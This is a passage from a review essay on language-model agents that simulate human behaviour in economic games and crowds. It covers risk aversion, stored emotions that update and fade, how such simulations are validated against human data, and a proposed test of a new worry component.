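Let *q* be the chance that the recipient returns the money. A sender who maximises the average payoff should send if 15*q* > 10, which means that *q* must exceed 67%. For a sender with a ρ of 0.8, the condition becomes

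$$15^{0.8}\,q > 10^{0.8}, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.72.$$

A sender who is not risk-averse but minds being cheated as much as losing another $5 needs 15*q* − 5(1 − *q*) > 10, so *q* must exceed 75%. Economists call this extra reluctance betrayal aversion. It does not arise in a lottery, where nobody chooses to cheat you. Fear could also lower the sender's estimate of *q* without changing risk aversion or betrayal aversion.

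The effect of risk aversion on cooperation depends on the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, defecting is a selfish player's dominant strategy, so risk aversion doesn't change that player's choice. It can affect only players who want to cooperate if others will. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues used, risk aversion favours contributing, because paying an equal share secures a certain outcome. With a ρ of 0.8, paying becomes worthwhile for the group at a 43% risk of catastrophe instead of 50%. An emotional component that lowered contributions in all of these games would not be simulating risk aversion.

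Researchers have studied both fear and attitudes to risk in social games, but they haven't separated these causes. Mozikov and colleagues' frightened agents usually defected more in the prisoner's dilemma, which any of these causes could explain. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) includes a trust-game prompt that calls the model a "risk-seeking" assistant, which varies the attitude to risk without inducing an emotion. Huynh and colleagues varied the risk itself rather than the agents' attitude to it.

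Lin and colleagues steered agents towards fear and five other emotions in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is risky, but neither hunter gains by deserting the other, so the game comes close to separating risk from exploitation. Based on their review of human research, Lin and colleagues expected fear to reduce trust and stag hunting but not cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though they based some of their expectations on theory because experiments were lacking. Averaged over all six emotions, no model's choices in the stag hunt moved as much as 8% of the possible range in the expected direction. That average is weak evidence about fear in particular, especially when the steering barely produced any fear.

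Beliefs about a partner are easier to change. In de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, older models cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described beforehand as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive. This difference is a sensible response to information and does not require fear to explain it. Sun and Zhang changed expectations inside the model, using a direction for whether other players will be generous. This direction shifted the model's predictions about others more than the direction for its own altruism did, so the two directions are at least partly separate. They tested only the effect on predictions, so the obvious next step is to lower an agent's expectations of others and measure whether it sends less money.

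An experiment could separate all three causes by offering a steered agent the same 70% odds in two versions. In one, a machine returns the money 70% of the time. In the other, the agent's partner comes from a group in which 70% return it. An agent that maximises its average payoff should send the money both times. If fear lowers ρ to 0.8, the agent should refuse both times. If fear makes it weigh being cheated as heavily as losing $5, it should send to the machine and refuse the partner. Asking the agent how likely this partner is to return the money would show whether its estimate still matched the stated 70%.

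## Emotional states that persist between decisions

In the experiments so far, agents either reported a new feeling for each decision or kept the emotion the experimenter assigned. People's feelings usually outlast a single decision but fade over time. Someone who loses money to a cheat in the first round of a game may still be irritable in the third, though less than before. To simulate this, a designer can store the agent's emotion outside the language model, usually as two or three numbers, and write a rule that updates them as things happen.

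An agent that is cheated but stores no emotion still has a record of the cheating in its memory. But it has to work out its reaction from that record every time, so it may react strongly in one round and not at all in the next. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen et al., 2026) calls this "emotional amnesia".

### Judging events against goals

Most of these designs borrow from appraisal theory, developed by psychologists such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer. According to the theory, an emotion arises from how someone judges an event against their goals. They consider whether the event helps or hinders them, who caused it, and whether they can cope with it. For example, someone who loses $10 is more likely to be angry at another person if they were cheated out of it than if it fell through a hole in their pocket.

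Researchers built the theory into agents long before language models. In EMA, a 2009 model by Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, appraisal is always fast, but the agent may take a while to work out what happened. Its emotion can therefore change, for example when it realises that an apparent accident was deliberate. Crowd simulators often used simpler rules that passed emotions directly from one agent to another. ESCAPES, an evacuation simulator, gave each agent a blend of its neighbours' emotions, weighted by distance and authority. Programmers had to write all these rules in advance. A language model can judge an event from a plain description, so newer designs let the model do this and store the resulting emotion in ordinary variables.

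### Moving part of the way towards a new emotion

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulated crowds of 10 to 26 agents in settings such as a concert and a building with a fire alarm. About every three seconds, the program describes to the language model what an agent can see and hear. The prompt also contains the agent's personality, its goal, its six latest memory notes, and its current valence and arousal. The model returns a target valence and arousal, together with a facial expression, a gesture and a way of moving. The program then moves the stored emotion part of the way to the target:

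$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,v_{\text{target}}$$

Here *v* is valence, from −1 to 1, and λ (lambda) is the rate, which is above 0 and at most 1. Arousal follows the same rule. Durupinar set the rate to 0.5, but 0.3 shows the steps more clearly. Suppose an agent has a valence of 0.2, and another player insults it for three rounds running. If the model chooses a target of −0.8 each time, then

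$$0.7(0.2) + 0.3(-0.8) = -0.10$$
$$0.7(-0.10) + 0.3(-0.8) = -0.31$$
$$0.7(-0.31) + 0.3(-0.8) \approx -0.46$$

Each step closes 30% of the remaining gap between valence and its target. If the other player apologises after the three bad rounds and the target returns to 0.2, valence rises to −0.26, −0.12, −0.03 and then 0.04, so the agent needs four good rounds to get back above zero.

The table shows why a low rate is not quite equivalent to a grudge, or a high rate to forgiveness.

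| Rate | Valence after three bad rounds | Good rounds until valence is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 3 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.68 | 3 |
| 0.9 | −0.80 | 1 |

At a rate of 0.1, the agent forgives slowly, but it also takes little offence. A grudge-holder takes offence quickly and forgives slowly, so it needs two rates. With 0.8 for getting worse and 0.1 for getting better, a single insult lowers valence from 0.2 to −0.60, and the agent needs 14 good rounds to get back above zero, which is longer than a ten-round game.

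A language model can produce a similar grudge with only one rate, because it chooses the target. It has access to the agent's current emotional state, so it may keep choosing a negative target after the apology. Durupinar's results suggest something like this. In one experiment, four calm agents called out reassurance almost constantly but lowered the share of time the others spent in panic only from 77% to 69%. Durupinar suggests that the model gives more weight to alarming signs than to reassuring ones.

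The choice of model mattered much more than the rate. Durupinar put four agents at one end of a line into a panic and ran the simulation with two models. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, their valence averaged −0.94 and the alarm spread along the line. With GPT-4o-mini, their valence averaged −0.31 and no other agent panicked in any of 20 runs. By contrast, changing the rate from 0.25 to 0.75 in an evacuation left the lasting share of alarmed agents between 22% and 24%. This fits the equation, in which every rate eventually reaches the same target. The rate could matter more in a six-round economic game, which may end before the emotion settles.

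The evacuation also shows that a group can keep an emotion going. The share of agents who were alarmed peaked at 47% and then levelled off at 22% on average, even though the agents were by then waiting somewhere safe. They could still see one another's alarm and become alarmed again. The level varied from 0% to 76% between runs, so the average is a poor predictor for any one crowd.

In a contribution game, a mood that followed this equation would be easy to mistake for the gradual revision of expectations that Fischbacher and Gächter describe. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to record both each agent's mood and what it expects from the others.

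### How emotions fade and come back

Fu and colleagues added emotions to the 25-character town from *Generative Agents*. Each character has scores between −1 and 1 for pleasure (also called valence), arousal, and dominance (how much in control the character feels). Dominance should help separate anger from fear, which have similar pleasure and arousal scores.

The language model updates these numbers after each exchange in a conversation, adding or subtracting a small amount for both speakers. It adjusts them again when enough important events have built up and the character reflects on its memories. In one example, a shopkeeper called Tom and a pharmacist called John gossip about Sam, a possible candidate for mayor whom Tom dislikes. Over four exchanges, Tom's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72, apparently because he has found an ally, while John's falls from 0.22 to −0.07 as he worries about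 supplies. Appraisal theory would predict such opposite reactions from people with different concerns.

Between events, all three numbers shrink towards zero:

$$s(t+\Delta t) = s(t)\,2^{-\Delta t/T}$$

*T* is the half-life, which Fu and colleagues set to 120 minutes. A character with a pleasure of −0.8 at 8 a.m. would be at −0.4 by 10 a.m. and −0.2 by noon if nothing else happened. This is the crowd model's rule with a target of zero and a rate of about 11% per 20-minute step, except that here the emotion fades without any judgment by the model.

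The program also stores each memory with its emotion. An insult can therefore stop affecting a character's general mood within hours, but some of the anger can return when the character meets the same person again. Of the designs described here, this one comes closest to simulating a grudge. The crowd model keeps only six notes, which cover about 15 to 20 seconds.

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) uses a rule that looks similar but would work badly for grudges. The program stores one named emotion and its intensity. A new event replaces the name, and the new intensity is 70% the event's strength and 30% the previous intensity, whatever the previous emotion was. In one test, an agent that had just been angry at an intensity of 0.60 achieved a goal, and its joy came out at 0.71, compared with 0.67 when it started from an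 intensity of 0.50. So an agent that has just been cheated would lose its anger and be a little happier than usual about its next partner's generosity, which might pass for relief but is the opposite of wariness.

Some designs skip appraisal. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, a 2026 paper, also stores three numbers representing emotional state outside the model, but estimates each turn's emotion from how positive or negative the wording is. This method is consistent and takes little compute. But if a partner politely explains that he is keeping all the money, the wording may score as positive and improve the agent's mood.

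### From stored numbers to a choice

A stored emotion affects behaviour only if it feeds into the decision. Fu and colleagues turn the character's scores on three emotion scales into a short text description instead of showing the language model the raw numbers. The program searches 264,705 short speech recordings, which human listeners had rated for the speaker's emotion on the same scales, and finds the three with the closest ratings. A model call then combines the emotion labels from those recordings with the character's personality and recent events to write the description, which goes into later prompts.

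This grounds the labels in human ratings, but when a label doesn't fit, the model can invent a reason for it in the description. After Tom reflected on a new delivery deal that he and John had arranged themselves, his arousal was high and his dominance was 0.99, and the lookup returned "surprise". The model then wrote that the deal had "caught even him off guard". Anything it writes next for Tom may build on that mistake.

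*Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) puts two further steps, desire and objective, between emotion and action. Its agents are delivery riders who decide whether to accept orders. The program calculates pleasure from the change in a rider's income, arousal from the change in stamina, and dominance from the rider's income rank, then converts these into one of seven emotions. When the emotion shifts markedly, the rider's desires may change. A rider who has been chasing income might go from sadness to surprise, notice that stamina is low while income is fine, and start to want rest. The program turns the new desire into an objective and writes it into the prompt that the language model uses to make its choice.

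Unlike a plain mood description, the prompt gives the rider something to aim for, so the model doesn't have to infer what a sad rider would do. But pleasure depends only on the latest change in income. If a rider's income falls one day and stays at that level the next, the pleasure score returns to zero. Any lasting effect must come through the desire, the objective or the rider's memory of past decisions.

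Basing pleasure on income also leaves out who is to blame for a loss. If a sender in a trust game lost $10 to a dishonest partner, this formula would give the same pleasure score as it would for a $10 lottery loss. The language model might still use its memory to tell the two losses apart, but the emotional component would not help.

In the crowd model, the language model chooses the target emotion and the outward behaviour in a single answer, so the updated emotion can influence behaviour only from the next call onwards. Even then it may have no visible effect. Durupinar placed two agents in calm surroundings with the same panicked state but different personalities, one anxious and one stable. In all 40 trials, the anxious agent frowned, moved in an agitated way and shielded itself, while the stable agent kept a neutral face and walked on purposefully. This may be realistic, since some people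 do hide panic, but a change in the stored emotion values is not evidence of a change in behaviour.

### The evidence for each design

None of the three main designs has faced a comparison with the recorded choices of individual people.

Fu and colleagues used three other language models to score conversations from characters with and without stored emotion on six qualities, including believability and emotional continuity. The table shows the scores out of 10 from one of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each arrow goes from the score without stored emotion to the score with it.

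| Model running the characters | Emotional continuity | Believability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.3 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 3.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.4 → 5.7 | 4.5 → 7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 → 6.7 | 4.4 → 8.1 |

The gain in continuity shows little more than that the component is active, because the judges were told to look for "lingering irritation, warmth, distrust" and the component adds a description of such feelings to the prompt. Believability is the more informative score. It rose for the two stronger models and fell for GPT-4o-mini with all three judges, possibly because the smaller model treated the description as an instruction to overact. Linguists also scored a subset of the conversations and mostly agreed with one another and with Claude. Their agreement makes the scores more trustworthy as ratings of dialogue, but nobody compared the characters' behavior with human behavior.

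Fu and colleagues also mapped the characters' relationships and found that characters tended to value each other about equally. The analysis left out all negative relationships, so we can't learn much from it about grudges.

No human data support the crowd model either. Durupinar compares its behaviour with psychological theory, with models of epidemics, and loosely with waves of movement in real crowds and schools of fish. She says the results are not calibrated to real evacuations.

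Ma and colleagues come closest to comparing their agents with humans. They simulated six riders over 30 days and compared the overall trend in competition with data from Zomato, a food-delivery company. They report that their agents followed the real trend more closely than agents using fixed rules, other learning methods or GPT-4o alone. But it is unclear what the trend measures, because they write that competition rises when incomes become more equal, while in their formula it rises when incomes become less equal. Their riders also turned down more orders than the other agents did, which Ma and colleagues interpret as human-like attention to health and effort. To support that interpretation, they would need to know which orders real riders refuse.

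Another of their tests measured how closely each rider's daily happiness followed daily income. The distance between the two curves was 265 for their agents, 274 for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and 326 for GPT-4o. The first two distances are only 3% apart. Some of the agreement between happiness and income is also built in, because the framework calculates pleasure from income.

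*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* tests agents on the Iowa Gambling Task, for which human data exist. It induced emotions in the agents but had no rule for updating them. The agent whose learning looked most human kept notes on its earlier attempts. Memory for what had worked seems to have mattered more in this task than a lasting mood.

### Removing parts of the system

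Fu and colleagues removed four parts of their system in turn. They tested one model, Kimi K2, and used Claude as the only judge. The caption to their results is inconsistent about which sign favours the full system, so the directions here follow the paper's text. Continuity fell by 1.72 points when the stored emotion no longer reached memory and dialogue, and by 1.94 when the model received the raw numbers instead of a description, so numbers alone seem to help this model little. Believability fell by 1.22 points when emotions never faded and by 1.41 without the human reference points.

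The full system also had drawbacks. Each of the four removals raised the scores for empathy and for following social rules, and three of them made emotional reactions more appropriate. Fu and colleagues see this as a realistic conflict between emotion and good manners. The emotions might equally be too strong, and only human conversations from similar situations could show which explanation is right.

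In the crowd model, when agents could not see any outward sign of each other's emotions, the time they spent in panic fell from 60% to 9%. Removing the personality description made anxious and stable agents react almost identically. But Durupinar never removed the stored emotion, for example by leaving the current valence and arousal out of the prompt. Without it, the agents would still have had their memory notes and could still have seen their neighbours panicking, so their panic might have lasted just as long.

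Ma and colleagues report no ablation. Their riders might refuse the same orders if the prompt left out emotion and only listed income, stamina and rank and asked what to prioritise.

The scores in Sentipolis cover only dialogue, so they can't show whether a character who speaks coldly to someone also treats that person worse. Tone and behavior can differ, as when Sun and Zhang's steered model sounded more forgiving but sent less money.

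## What a match with human behaviour proves

Most agents with lasting emotions have never been compared with humans making the same choices. Cross and colleagues did compare theirs, and with strategic reflection the agents reproduced five of the six effects in the gossip and exclusion experiment. Such a match might suggest that people also decide by working out what will earn them most. It might also suggest that the same agents can predict how people would behave under rules nobody has tried yet. The first conclusion is about explanation and the second is about prediction. They need different evidence, and an agent can support one without supporting the other.

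### Reproducing a result and explaining it

A slide rule multiplies numbers by lining up two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. It gets the right answers, but the philosopher Carl Craver points out that most people don't multiply that way. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) applies his point to simulations built on language models, sorting them into four levels according to what the researchers have supplied. The right-hand column applies these levels to a public goods game.

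| Level | What the researchers supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents contribute and gossip while the researchers watch |
| 1 | A precisely defined pattern to reproduce | Contributions should fall over six rounds |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, and an account of which parts of the simulation stand for what in people | The strategic component stands for people's own payoff reasoning |
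| 3 | Evidence that bears on the hypothesis and could count against it | People who think more about payoffs contribute less |

Cross and colleagues' work reaches at least level 2. They also removed components from their agents to see what changed, which Zhao and colleagues accept as evidence. But such an ablation only shows what the agents' behaviour depends on. Removing the logarithmic scales from a slide rule would stop it from multiplying, but we would learn nothing about how people do arithmetic.

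Prediction does not always require knowing the causes. Moving a barometer's needle has no effect on the weather, but a forecaster can still use the barometer to predict rain as long as its past readings have matched what happened. Zhao and colleagues argue that to predict the effect of a change nobody has observed, a simulation needs plausible causes as well as a good record. Cross and colleagues make predictions of this kind about private punishment and open discussion.

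Many simulations are never objectively compared with people. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Roughly half included an objective check against outside evidence. In 22 of the 35, the main check was whether the results seemed plausible to people or to another language model, and in 15 this was the only check. Most studies reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg ask for a test that fits the simulation's purpose, data from real people, and results that hold over repeated runs. Cross and colleagues did better than most on all three, although they had only five runs of the gossip game.

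### Adding components until the result fits

A model with enough adjustable parameters can be made to fit almost any data. A prompt in ordinary English can be adjusted in a great many ways, so a match with human behaviour may show only that the prompt was tuned to produce it. According to Larooij and Törnberg, nearly all current studies adjust only the prompt, generally to make the agents look more believable.

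Suppose a useless component has a 10% chance of appearing to fix a simulation. A researcher who tries four such components, each with an independent chance, will find at least one apparent success with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34.$$

The effect of strategic reflection is too large to be due to chance. But a component that corrects GPT-4o's excessive generosity can improve the match with human behaviour even if nothing in human decision-making corresponds to it.

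The same could easily happen with punishment. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a social norm, and had people judge how the offender and various observers would feel and react. Six language models predicted condemnation or punishment in cases where people expected observers to do nothing. The models' predictions were worst for observers socially distant from the offender, and the onlooker in a third-party punishment game is usually a stranger.

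Rai and colleagues tested what models expect of others, which may differ from what an agent does. But an agent's choice is the model's continuation of a story about a character, so the same bias could affect it. All of Cross and colleagues' base agents punished, and the four models in *Outraged AI* punished about twice as often as people did. The bias doesn't appear everywhere, since most of the ordinary models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested hardly punished when they could give rewards instead.

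Suppose a designer adds a component that makes the agent consider what it would lose by punishing, and the rate of punishment falls to the human level. The agent would match human behaviour better, but this would not show that people hold back because of what they would lose. They may have a different reason, such as thinking the matter is none of their business.

Revising a model after it fails is normal in science, including economics. Cross and colleagues' rule of starting with the simplest agent also gave them less freedom to pick one that matched human behaviour by chance, but the revised agents still need an independent test.

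### Experiments the model has read about

Language models train on scientific papers, including papers about these games. An agent that reproduces a human pattern may therefore be repeating a published result, a problem known as data leakage. Larooij and Törnberg consider it a serious risk whenever researchers validate a simulation against well-known social patterns.

The public goods results are some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that an agent will reproduce any result described in its training data. The decline in contributions is among the best-known findings in the field, but Cross and colleagues' agents did not reproduce it without strategic reflection, nor did the agents of Teo or of Liu and colleagues.

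A component could still prompt the model to recall what it has read. The strategic question mentions selfishness and earnings, and a model that has read many accounts of free riding may simply continue the familiar story. An experimenter could check by changing the payoffs so that free riding is no longer the selfish choice. If the pot in a four-player game is multiplied by five instead of two, each point returns 1.25 points to the player who gave it, so a selfish player should contribute everything. An agent that works out its payoffs would do so, while one that repeats the familiar story would keep free riding.

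Leakage is a bigger problem for explanation than for prediction, because a recited result doesn't depend on the component's reasoning at all. If the aim is prediction, a model can learn from human experiments, provided the test experiment is not one of them.

### Other wordings and other models

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a personality prompt matters compared with the model that receives it. They gave 17 open models one of five descriptions, ranging from someone who puts fairness above personal gain to someone who "ruthlessly" pursues their own interests. The models then played an ultimatum game over €40, in which a proposer could offer either half or €8, and a responder could accept or reject an offer of €8. The researchers compared the agents with 4,166 people who had played the same game and filled in a questionnaire measuring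 the same trait.

As the description in the prompt went from least to most selfish, the share of proposer agents that made the fair offer fell from 91% to 17%. In people it fell from 90% to 34%, so the agents changed in the right direction but by too much. Personality explained 37% of the variation in the agents' offers, and the choice of model explained 23%.

Among responder agents, the choice of model explained 42% of the variation and personality only 4%. Their acceptance rate was 69% at the least selfish level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the most selfish level. In the paper's results, more selfish people rejected the €8 far more often, though its introduction describes the opposite pattern. Either way, one standard deviation of the trait changed people's odds of accepting by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for the agents.

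Ferraz and colleagues then tried a more forceful prompt on five of the models, spelling out what each personality implied for the payoffs. Responders followed the trait more consistently, but every model's acceptance rates moved further from the human rates. A designer who checked only for consistency would have counted this as an improvement.

An earlier study of the dictator game, Ji Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), found no clear pattern in how the model and the prompt affected the match with human behaviour. That probably doesn't hold in general, because some effects do survive rewording. All 26 of Liu and colleagues' sentences about maximising money lowered contributions. But a researcher can't know in advance which effects will survive, so testing a component in one wording on one model is only a small part of the testing it needs.

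Researchers may not even be able to repeat an experiment exactly. Zhao and colleagues warn that companies can update the models they sell access to, or add hidden instructions, without telling the researchers who use them. Using an open model with saved weights avoids this problem, but it may not be the model the researcher wanted to study.

### Averages and the people behind them

Pooled over all five personalities, Ferraz and colleagues' agents accepted the unfair offer 80.0% of the time, and people accepted it 81.0% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant. But the agents' average combines models that behaved very differently from one another. Five of the 17 models accepted every offer whatever their personality, and another accepted only 20%.

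The match also depended on the mix of personalities among the agents. Each personality had the same number of agents, but most of the human participants must have scored towards the unselfish end, since 81% of the human proposers made the fair offer. Weighting the agents to reflect this would probably have lowered acceptance to below 80%.

Too little variety is the more common problem, as in Cross and colleagues' punishment study. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra points. Language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17.

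A simulation can match the average human response and still make bad predictions if it leaves out the variation between people. For example, if 40% of responders in a $10 ultimatum game accept anything and 60% insist on half, the average minimum acceptable offer is $3. A simulation in which every agent has a minimum of exactly $3 matches this average, and a proposer who relied on it would offer $3 and expect to keep $7. But 60% of the real responders would reject that offer, so the proposer would earn $2.80 on average, compared with $5 from offering half.

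Better information about individuals can restore some of the variety. Anthis and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for one to two hours each and built an agent from every transcript. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The differences among these agents came from real people, whereas another language model generated Cross and colleagues' 40 characters.

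### What a component's name adds

A component called "emotion" may affect an agent's words more than its choices. Ferraz and colleagues asked every agent to justify its decision. Fairness was mentioned in 89% of justifications from agents with the least selfish personality and 9% from those with the most selfish. Responders as well as proposers shifted towards self-interested language, although the responders' choices followed no such trend. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the personality's language without a matching change in motivation. They didn't measure motives directly, but the result is a good reason not to treat an agent's stated reasons as proof of what drove its choice.

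In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) tried to build an agent whose parts do what their names suggest. COGENT simulates a person using a desktop computer. Separate modules determine what the person notices on the screen, what they remember, how they interpret it, how they feel about their progress and what they do next. Each module receives only certain information from the others, so a researcher can edit one and trace the effects.

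In one demonstration, Chi and colleagues changed only the starting level of frustration. When a report wouldn't open, the less frustrated agent tried again and succeeded, while the more frustrated one gave up after one attempt and chose to ask for help. This links feeling to action more clearly than a mood description in a prompt does. But the researchers picked the example during development, so it doesn't show how reliably frustration has that effect.

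For each of 1,208 recorded human actions, COGENT was given the same screen and preceding steps as the person, and it predicted the exact next action 59.8% of the time. An agent told to simulate a user, but without COGENT's modules, was right 53.7% of the time. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4.

The six-point gain is statistically solid, but COGENT makes several model calls for each action. On a separate set of 43 tasks, Chi and colleagues added a control that made roughly as many calls, proposing five actions independently and taking a majority vote. COGENT's overall mix of clicks, typing and other actions was closer to people's than the control's was. The order of its actions was not significantly closer, with a distance from people of 0.511 compared with 0.532 for the control. Chi and colleagues report no such control for the 1,208 actions, so extra computation may account for some of the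 six points.

In these runs, the full agent predicted 57.3% of the recorded actions. Neither clearing its working memory nor preventing it from forming intermediate intentions made a significant difference, but accuracy fell to 53.6% when the agent could no longer check whether its previous action had worked. Almost half of the matches it lost were moments when the person had stopped, which makes sense because deciding you have finished requires knowing that something worked. The module that updates feelings was inactive, so these edits did not test its contribution.

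The evidence on feelings comes from another dataset, in which 42 people rated seven states, including effort, frustration and time pressure, after computer tasks. Chi and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of states was related in people and in COGENT. The two rankings of the 21 pairs agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.86, but the strengths of the relationships in COGENT were often far from those in people.

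The links between feelings and actions matched less well. People under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while COGENT tended to switch slightly more. People who reported more effort took more steps per unit of work. The estimate for COGENT was similar, but neither of its two links was statistically significant. With only one run of 55 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real link.

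A language model can learn from text that effort and frustration tend to go together. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the shared meanings of these words may explain some of the agreement. Text contains much less information about how a tired person uses a mouse. An emotion component in an economic game could have the same weakness, with feelings that relate to one another realistically but affect contributions in the wrong way.

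### Where simulations already predict well

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these problems and still think the method is worth pursuing. Besides the interview study, they cite a test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects. In another project, a Llama model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments outperformed existing cognitive models.

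These successes came from simple prompting, training on human choices, and long interviews, not from adding a strategy or emotion component. They also mostly concern separate answers or average effects. In a repeated game, agents respond to each other's mistakes, so good survey predictions don't guarantee a good simulation of a group.

Anthis and colleagues also suggest that models' training as helpful assistants makes them too agreeable to simulate people well. GPT-4 tends to trust the other player more than people do and, unlike people, becomes even more trusting when told that it needs to trust them. As one remedy, they propose asking the model to predict people's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing a character. If that works as well as a full simulation, a researcher who only wants a prediction doesn't need the agents.

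For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm. Larooij and Törnberg likewise see early theorising as perhaps the most productive use. Zhao and colleagues describe a university emergency team that spent a year helping to design simulations of this kind. The team doubted the predictions but found the mistakes useful, because a wrongly simulated evacuation reminded them of things they knew but had not written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps.

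Even an agent that plays games such as the prisoner's dilemma exactly as people do may be a poor guide to how those people treat their neighbours. The philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova argue that the prisoner's dilemma has explained little that social scientists want to know about the world, despite more than 16,000 articles on it since 1960.

### A test for a new component

Feinberg and colleagues suspected that players in their gossip game feared being taken advantage of. A designer could use that game to develop a component that prompts each agent to say how worried it is about this, then settle every detail of the component before testing it on a game that is not in any model's training data.

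The new game could be a public goods game with a partial refund. Each point in the pot returns half a point to the player who gave it. A player who gives more than the average of the other three also gets 0.4 points per point given, which the experimenter provides without changing the pot. Even with the refund, a player loses 0.1 points for each point given, so keeping everything is still the best selfish choice whatever the others do. However, someone who holds back for fear of being exploited now has much less to lose. If worry matters, the refund should raise contributions, whereas players who reason only about their own payoffs should give no more than before. Contributions could also rise simply because players lose less by giving, so the clearest sign of worry would be a larger increase among the players who worry most.

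Ten people who haven't seen the gossip results could each write a version of the question about worry. For each version, the designer would also test a neutral component of equal length that uses the same number of model calls, such as a question about what the room looks like. If the neutral component also makes the agents behave more like humans, worry doesn't explain the improvement. Repeating the test on four base models, at least two of them open, would show whether the effect comes from the component or from one company's training.

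Ten worry questions, ten neutral ones and a version with neither make 21 versions of the game. Running each version ten times on each of four models takes 840 runs. Suppose each run has 24 agents and six rounds, and each agent makes five calls per round, with about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of input and 200 of output per call. At the mid-2025 GPT-4.1 prices that Larooij and Törnberg quote, the 840 runs would cost about $3,400. Running the game both with and without the refund would double that.

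The designer would publish the predictions before recruiting people to play both versions. A random half would report their worry each round, since being asked might change what they do. The comparison should cover the direction and size of the refund's effect, the spread of contributions, and whether more worried players give less and respond more to the refund. Differences between groups of people would show how close a match is reasonable to expect. Comparing the simulation with a direct forecast from each model, made without agents, would show whether the simulation had added anything.

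If the worry agents came closer to people than both the neutral agents and the direct forecasts did, for most wordings and models, it would be reasonable to use them to predict behaviour in similar games. Evidence that fear explains people's behaviour would have to come mainly from the human players. The refund would need to raise their contributions, with the largest increase among the most worried players. Otherwise, it would be doubtful that the component explains how people behave, however well it had reproduced the decline in the gossip game.
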